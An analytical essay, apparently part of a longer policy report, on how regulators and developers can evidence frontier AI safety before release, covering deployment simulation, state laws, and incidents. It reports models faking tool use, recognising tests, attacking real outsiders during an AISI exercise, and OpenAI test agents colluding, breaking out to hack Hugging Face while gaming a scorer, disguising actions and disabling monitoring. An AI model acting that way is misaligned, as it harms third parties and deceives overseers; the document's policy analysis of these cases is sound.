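OpenAI has studied how well its tests predict a model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about which tools a model had used. OpenAI's existing tests include requests that had caused trouble before. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, tests using those requests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54 percent of the time, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

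In another method, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations were a random sample of the traffic they studied, the share of bad replies could serve as a forecast of the rate after release. This method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour, and its estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

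The forecasts still included large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test software and the real service, which engineers can probably fix. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

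The method can't reliably find very rare failures either. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Past conversations also reveal little about a new model's abilities if earlier users had no reason to use them.

This approach is attractive to regulators because real use can prove a forecast wrong. A law could require developers to file predicted failure rates before release and compare them with the real ones a few months later. A developer whose forecasts were often wrong by a factor of 20 would then find it harder to persuade the regulator that its next model was safe. A new company with no users would be at a disadvantage because it has no conversations to replay, but the researchers got useful though less accurate forecasts from a public collection of old chats.

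Other evidence suggests that test scores are a poor guide to how models perform in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the tests correctly and mistook 5.4 percent of the real conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question.

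Some models raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test makes models behave better. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a difference in compliance of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Measurements of how well models spot tests are also unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and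 colleagues, 2026) found that the models' ranking could change with a seemingly minor choice of which model produced the examples of real use.

Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of the records from its automated audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model would have behaved much worse, slightly worse or no worse in real use.

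Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The rating seems defensible if it also reflects safeguards and evidence about training, but it would be much weaker if it rested only on behaviour in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

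Misuse tests suffer less from this problem. In the example safety case, the danger comes from a person seeking an answer, so the test would mislead only if the model hid its willingness to help that person. Clymer and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because models in 2024 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer relying on that reason today would need newer evidence.

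A bad result is much harder to explain away than a good one. In July 2026, a month after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of customers, AISI gave the model an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of them, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

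The model often reasoned that these people were part of the simulation. AISI staff then recreated the exercise, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's justifications for believing this were invalid. The model also frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

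At a failure rate of nine in 43, even five runs would have exposed the problem about 70 percent of the time. Tests are therefore good at proving that a model has a common and serious fault, which helps a state that has to prove danger. A developer that has to prove safety before release must show that the model has no such fault, and tests are much worse at proving that.

The July incident also changed how people read later clean results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in similar tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of the test. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

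Most known loss-of-control incidents come from testing. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 of them. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or test environments connected to public services. Only one happened after release. This may mean that testing catches problems early, or that testers keep better records than customers do. Either way, a safety case that began at release would miss most of them.

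### Can anyone write an honest case for the strongest models?

Several AISI publications support the view that nobody can prove an AI model safe before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They add that many of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. If tests can't rule out rare failures, the model may recognise the tests, and monitoring is getting worse, then a developer that claims to have shown its strongest model to be safe is either mistaken or using "safe" loosely. A legal duty to write a safety case might then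 produce long documents that give a false sense of security, as some files do under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation.

The reply is that a safety case can be useful without guaranteeing anything, because writing one reveals what the developer doesn't know. *Defeater Cards* reports that filling in the forms exposed limits in developers' knowledge of how people would operate their drones. The limitations section of Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A regulator who reads that can ask for more evidence or refuse the release, and would have much less basis for either decision with only a page of good test scores.

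An honest case can also support a narrower release. Anthropic already releases its strongest models in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

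Limiting the number of users reduces how many failures could occur after the same tests. A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 90,000 times a day if it answers 300 million requests a day. If only vetted customers use it and they send 100,000 requests a day, that number falls to 30, and staff could investigate each failure.

A weakness of this argument is that vetted customers often get the version with fewer safeguards. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving unprompted. AISI is about as trustworthy as users get, yet Mythos 5 took actions that affected outsiders during AISI's test. A safety case for limited release would therefore have to specify both who may use the model and which systems it can reach.

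## What developers have filed and who has checked it

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it. As of December 2026, the laws mostly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already do so, and similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. China requires companies to make a filing for many public AI services before launch, and the US government tests some models before release if the developer agrees.

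| Rule | What the developer provides | Must anyone approve it? | If it is late, thin or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published report by the day of release | No | Release can go ahead; the state can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same report, plus a statement of who owns the company | No | The same, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
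| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No | As in New York |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Report to the regulator before release | No | Release can go ahead; the regulator can demand information or access, or order a recall |
| China, 2023 measures | Security assessment and filing | The regulator handles the filing | A covered service is not supposed to open without one |
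| US voluntary testing | Access to the model, if the developer agrees | No | Release can go ahead |

### California's report on release day

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents involving certain dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without human supervision. By the day they release a new or substantially modified model, these developers must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the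 results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The developer publishes the report on its own website and needs nobody's approval. Under REACH, ECHA checks that every section of a file has been filled in before the company can sell a chemical. California has no such check. The attorney general can sue afterwards, but the act doesn't provide for withdrawing the model. The vetoed SB 1047 included a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has one, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

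It would be easy to prove in court that a developer published no report, but harder to prove that a report was too thin, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. If a statement is misleading, the attorney general must show that it was materially misleading, and the developer has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

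SB 53 places a burden of proof on developers in its chapter on whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee even without the report, but developers don't have to prove anything about a model to that standard.

The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises three months of red teaming before each release and does only two has broken the law, while one that promises none and does a week has not, even though the first tested far more. Wagner found a similar incentive in environmental law, where firms that study their own products expose themselves to penalties. SB 53 limits the problem by making developers publish and justify any material change to a framework,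 so outsiders can see when a developer weakens its commitments. But developers have 30 days to publish the change and may release their next model before then.

The maximum fine of $1 million is small, at 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. In the theory section's worked example, a month of delay cost the developer and its users $40 million, so the maximum fine would equal the cost of about 18 hours of delay. A public lawsuit might hurt a developer more than the fine would.

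Developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only seven items, including the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They could supply all seven without running any safety tests. The threshold spares startups some paperwork, but a laboratory with rich investors and few sales could train a model as dangerous as a large company's and would be less able to pay for any damage it caused. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future and that it might then need another law.

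Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The public can't see these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into an outside company's network during a test and copied some data, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer to escape its controls.

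The office must report to the governor and legislature on the incidents it has reviewed every year, starting in 2027. No one is required to count how many transparency reports were late or incomplete, although ECHA keeps a similar count when it checks registration files.

Supporters call California's approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, then verifies their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment a year after it passed. Their paper, *Trust but Verify*, describes the act as a critical first step that will generate evidence for later laws. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it hears enough about serious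 incidents. By their account, the state has begun trusting companies but has not yet begun much of the verification. One of them has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, so they know the system well but are not detached from it.

### New York's licence and Illinois's audit

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53, including the transparency report that nobody has to approve. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days allowed by SB 53.

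The act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the listed contents of the statement are only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, with nothing about the safety of its models. A developer that never files would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the scheme's running costs.

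This clause could still become important because it covers models from development onwards, including before release. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office might try to add safety information to the form. A developer would probably object that the legislature meant only the listed items, although the act separately lets the office consider further reporting requirements.

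The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause and adds a requirement for an annual independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duties to publish a framework and commission audits begin in 2028.

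The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. An auditor could discover that a published summary left out a bad test result, which an outsider who sees only the published version could not. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are, not whether its models are safe, so a developer that fully followed a weak framework would pass. Because the audit is annual, the auditor will also spend much of the time on models the developer has already replaced.

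Requirements for outside assessment have been hard to pass in state legislatures. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act included one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. These laws are therefore better evidence of what large developers would accept than of what would make a model safe enough to release.

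### The European report to a regulator

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The delay gave developers time to prepare, and it also meant the Commission could not order a recall during a year in which companies released several generations of models.

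Developers can comply with the EU's rules by following its code of practice, or they can choose another way. Those that sign the code must give the Commission's AI Office a report before placing a model with systemic risks on the market. The report covers the risks the developer identified, its analysis of them and what it did to reduce them, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP. The developer must repeat the whole process before a significant update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this went "far beyond current industry practices". CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

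A European regulator receives a safety report before release, which no American state requires, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a response. If the report lacks detail, the Commission can ask for more, demand access to the model or order a recall while people are already using the model. A recall would come too late for weights that have been downloaded. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also accepts that the plans developers describe to the AI Office may change, so the office can't rely on a promise to add a safeguard after launch.

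### China's filing before launch

Under measures from 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer the public generative AI with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps registries of the algorithms and models. Chinese companies have continued to launch AI services under this system, so requiring a filing before launch does not necessarily stop an AI industry.

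The Chinese system is weaker evidence about pre-release checks for catastrophic risk. Carvao describes it as deeply tied to information control and content restrictions. Testing a chatbot for forbidden political content is fairly simple, because officials can write sensitive questions and read the answers. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rare expertise and may require long trials with volunteers. A quick political review is therefore a poor guide to how long a pathogen review would take.

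China also differs in what triggers a filing. It requires one when a service reaches the public and could influence opinion, so a very capable model that a company used only for its own research would fall outside the rule as Carvao describes it. The system also illustrates the danger that a government could use licensing for purposes other than safety. Carvao therefore wants any American review to cover only clearly defined high-risk capabilities.

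### What CAISI's tests can achieve

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for security risks. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff can examine models before and after release, and their work includes trying to bypass safeguards. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

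The White House considered going further after Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, describing a possible order under which models would be released "after they've been proven safe". The order issued on 2 June only set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to their models.

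A developer can walk away from this arrangement at any time, as Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, points out in a memo for the think tank Third Way. It can also keep a model back from CAISI, release one before the tests are finished, or ignore the results. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. That is good evidence that the tests are useful, but the companies presumably wanted to fix those faults anyway. Their cooperation is not much of a guide to what a developer would do if CAISI found a problem that it could fix only by postponing a launch for three months. (The government did suspend access to Fable 5 in June, but it used export controls to do so.)

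Critics fear that a compulsory version would be slow. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, would accept reviews that took "a few days or a few weeks". In the theory section's worked example, cutting the review from three months to two weeks would increase the gain from pre-release proof by about $100 million, from $130 million to about $230 million, if it led to the same safety work. The shorter review would break even if that work reduced the risk by a little over half as much as intended. However, a review that quick would need staff who could start as soon as the model was ready.

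CAISI's budget is about $15 million. Sexton thinks this is too little for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. Sexton advocates compulsory vetting, but the memo cites groups across the political spectrum that also consider CAISI short of staff and money. If Congress made vetting compulsory without adding money, CAISI could end up with a backlog like the EPA's.

### How far outsiders can vouch for a developer

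An outside assessment may mean a week with a public chatbot or months with a company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. An auditor at the top level could rule out significant deception by the developer.

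Level 1 is already the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend level 2, which requires more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A law that required certainty that a developer was hiding nothing would therefore require an audit that nobody can yet perform.

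Most outside assessments are shallow. Brundage and colleagues found that they usually rely on public information and products. Developers that grant more access normally do so under a private contract, and they can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and whether anyone publishes the results. An evaluator given a few days before launch may therefore miss a fault that a longer test would have found, and readers of the report may not know how long the evaluator had.

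Many of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or might sell audits to them, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But they worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise, and recommend a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the developer's. Illinois requires good access and some independence for auditors, but they will mostly check whether companies followed their own rules.

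### How many models has nobody outside assessed?

No law requires anyone to keep a public list of capable models that have had no outside assessment, so any total is a rough estimate. Suppose ten developers each release a new or substantially modified frontier model every six weeks, which makes about 87 a year. Even if CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations in a single year, each on a different model, 47 of the 87 (54 percent) would have gone without one. The real share could be higher if CAISI tested some models more than once, or lower because other bodies, such as AISI, also test models. The estimate depends most on the assumed number of releases: with five developers there would be about 43 models, and CAISI could have covered nearly all of them.

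CSIS lists five companies as having agreements with CAISI. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not on the list, and some of them publish their models' weights. CAISI could download and test such a model without an agreement, but usually only once everyone else could download it. People can also modify a downloaded model and publish the result. Hardly any of the people who do this will have $500 million in revenue, so the state laws will not require them to assess catastrophic risk, even if they have removed every safeguard.

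Models used only inside companies are harder to count. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a developer can run thousands of copies internally without publishing a transparency report. Officials may receive a summary of the risks, but outsiders usually learn that such a model exists only when the company mentions it. Any public estimate of the number of unassessed models will therefore be too low.

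If CAISI spent its whole budget on assessing 87 models a year, it would have about $172,000 for each. A budget of $100 million would allow about $1.1 million per model. Neither figure accounts for later modifications to the models or CAISI's other duties.

### Are these the new REACH files?

Developers' reports are self-certified, like REACH registration files. ECHA found gaps in most of the files it checked, so AI reports that nobody checks probably have gaps too. When reporting was still voluntary, California's legislators found that some developers did not report consistently or in enough detail.

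There are far fewer AI reports than REACH files, though, so checking them would be much easier. With 87 frontier models a year, having two experts spend two weeks on each transparency report would take about eight full-time staff, so a state could review every report even if it couldn't afford to test every model. The experts would notice missing tests, vague results and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, but they would need access to the model or the company's records to find out whether a developer had run a test badly or left out an embarrassing result.

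When a developer publishes both a model and a report on it, outside researchers can also test the report's claims within days, which is much harder with a 90-day study of rats. They can't test claims about a model that a company uses only internally, and with a downloadable model they may find a mistake too late.

A regulator also has far less time to check an AI model than a chemical. If a developer released a new model every six weeks and a regulator took three months to check the report on one, two newer models would be out before the regulator finished. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest stating the conditions under which each finding holds and automatically withdrawing the finding when those conditions change.

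Auditors would also look closely at a company's management and safety culture from time to time, review major changes such as a new release when they happen, and use software to monitor the parts that change constantly. Illinois's annual audit could cover management and safety culture. For major changes and constant monitoring, none of the three state laws provides more than the developer's own report.

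## Cases of action taken after the fact

When a developer can release a model without anyone's approval, the state can act only after somebody notices a problem. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two new models three days after their release. In November, California sued OpenAI over a break-in its AI agents carried out during a test in July.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

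Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

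Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Sexton, Amazon's warning reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

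The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the report was weak evidence of danger. Suppose an official had thought there was a 10 percent chance that Fable was unacceptably dangerous. If testers can find a jailbreak this narrow in every dangerous model and in 95 percent of acceptable ones, the report should have raised the official's estimate only to about 10.5 percent.

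Nearly everything the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. The government may have had intelligence it could not share. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which would be odd if the government had proof of a serious weakness. The government published no assessment, so outsiders can't check either account.

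Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new screening program that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and to have its own staff work alongside them.

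Anthropic could reverse the release quickly because it hosted both models. It also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, so it could look for misuse that had already happened.

### A licence without published rules

The directive moved the burden of proof to Anthropic. Until that Friday evening, people could use Fable unless the government objected. Afterwards, nobody could use it until Anthropic had satisfied officials, who had not published their criteria and with whom it had to negotiate in private. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes drug-style licensing for AI but argues that even a formal licensing law would have been better, because it would have required officials to tie their decision to specific risks, publish their reasons and allow an appeal.

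Cato also predicts retaliation against companies that skip the voluntary tests. The Fable case is poor evidence for this, since Anthropic had taken part in them. The case suggests instead that cooperating with one group of officials gives a developer little protection from another.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. It objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Critics of pre-release proof make the same objection to a standard no developer can meet, so acting after release still leaves the problem of choosing a standard.

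Sexton concludes that Congress should replace such improvised decisions with compulsory review before every frontier release. He notes that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order, and asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The evidence on this is mixed. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with immediate effect. (Anthropic had reportedly refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.)

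A regular review would make decisions more predictable, but it might not have caught this jailbreak, which thousands of hours of testing had missed. The state would still need some power to act after release, and a published measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. The scale is sensible, although the companies would be writing the test for their own products.

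The government has a reasonable defence. If the technique had been a universal jailbreak, weeks of careful assessment would have left a powerful hacking tool available to anyone. An 18-day suspension is also much less severe than a permanent ban. But the government could have suspended access on the Friday and still published its reasons the following week.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to test how well its models could exploit security holes in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts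 AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

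OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks the company had ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out of the test environment. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Unlike DuPont, which knew about the effects of PFAS and kept quiet, OpenAI did not know, by its own account, what its agents were doing. Only a duty to monitor would help with a danger that the developer has failed to notice, because a duty to report covers only known dangers.

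The best public evidence comes from the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI invited them, chose the dates and questions they would cover, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and say they disclosed in the report whenever OpenAI removed anything else they considered important.

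Even with full cooperation, the evidence was difficult to use. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own actions, though only on a small scale. A court that relies on such records will need an expert to explain how far it can trust them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to a model's training.

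A check at release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model with strong hacking skills would probably ask for a very similar test. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for such tests to see what it can do. A law that required more tests before release could therefore increase the danger unless it also set rules for running them safely. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

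Internal use creates a similar risk. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### What California has to prove

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, just over four months after the attack began. Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking the court to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. The suit relies on two general laws that were not written for AI.

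Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated unfair competition law by misleading the public with promises of secure test environments and close monitoring. This is probably the easier part of the case, because the state can compare what the company promised with what it did and does not have to show how dangerous the models are. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on this ground, so the law, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to promise less.

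The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably harms a community. California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2003), requires proof that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Causation is often the weakest part of the claim. Morgan Lewis' *Plastics recycling fraud and the continued expansion of public nuisance claims* (2025) reports that a New York court rejected a nuisance claim over plastic packaging because other people had thrown the packaging away, while a California court relied on earlier cases about handguns and opioids to let a similar claim proceed. OpenAI can't easily blame a third party, since its own agents carried out the attack during its own test.

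The state may have more trouble showing harm to the public. The break-in mainly hurt one company and is over, so Bonta needs to show a continuing danger. The complaint lists other targets, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state does not have the details of those incidents, which could range from trivial to serious. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

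EPA had much the same problem under the original section 4 of TSCA, which required it to have data about a chemical before it could demand data. California is in a better position, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. But the two sides may argue for months about which documents, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models by the time a judge rules.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, a rule for all developers would be better than a lawsuit against one, but that doesn't justify leaving OpenAI alone.

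If California wins, the court can make OpenAI run future tests differently. That would be useful, but the public has already borne the risk, and the court can't undo the break-in or make stolen information secret again.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Private plaintiffs have also sued developers over released models. In November 2025, about 18 months after GPT-4o came out, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, including claims of wrongful death. The suits allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If the allegation is true, the company had the evidence before release, and a duty to give its test results to a regulator might have revealed the warnings in time.

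The lawsuits could give companies another reason not to write such warnings down. The plaintiffs still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a person's distress may have had several causes.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). One of its claims is strict liability, under which the state could win by showing that a defective product caused harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. At least eight states were suing over ChatGPT by mid-November. Much of the law is unsettled. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the theories in one such case as untested, including a claim that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

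### When the weights are public

Anthropic could respond to the Fable report because it controlled every copy the public used. It switched the model off, added a screening program, and brought Mythos back for selected organisations first. It could not have done any of this if it had published the weights on 9 June. By 12 June, people in many countries would have had copies on their own machines, where nobody screens requests or keeps records of misuse. They could also have trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then shared the altered version.

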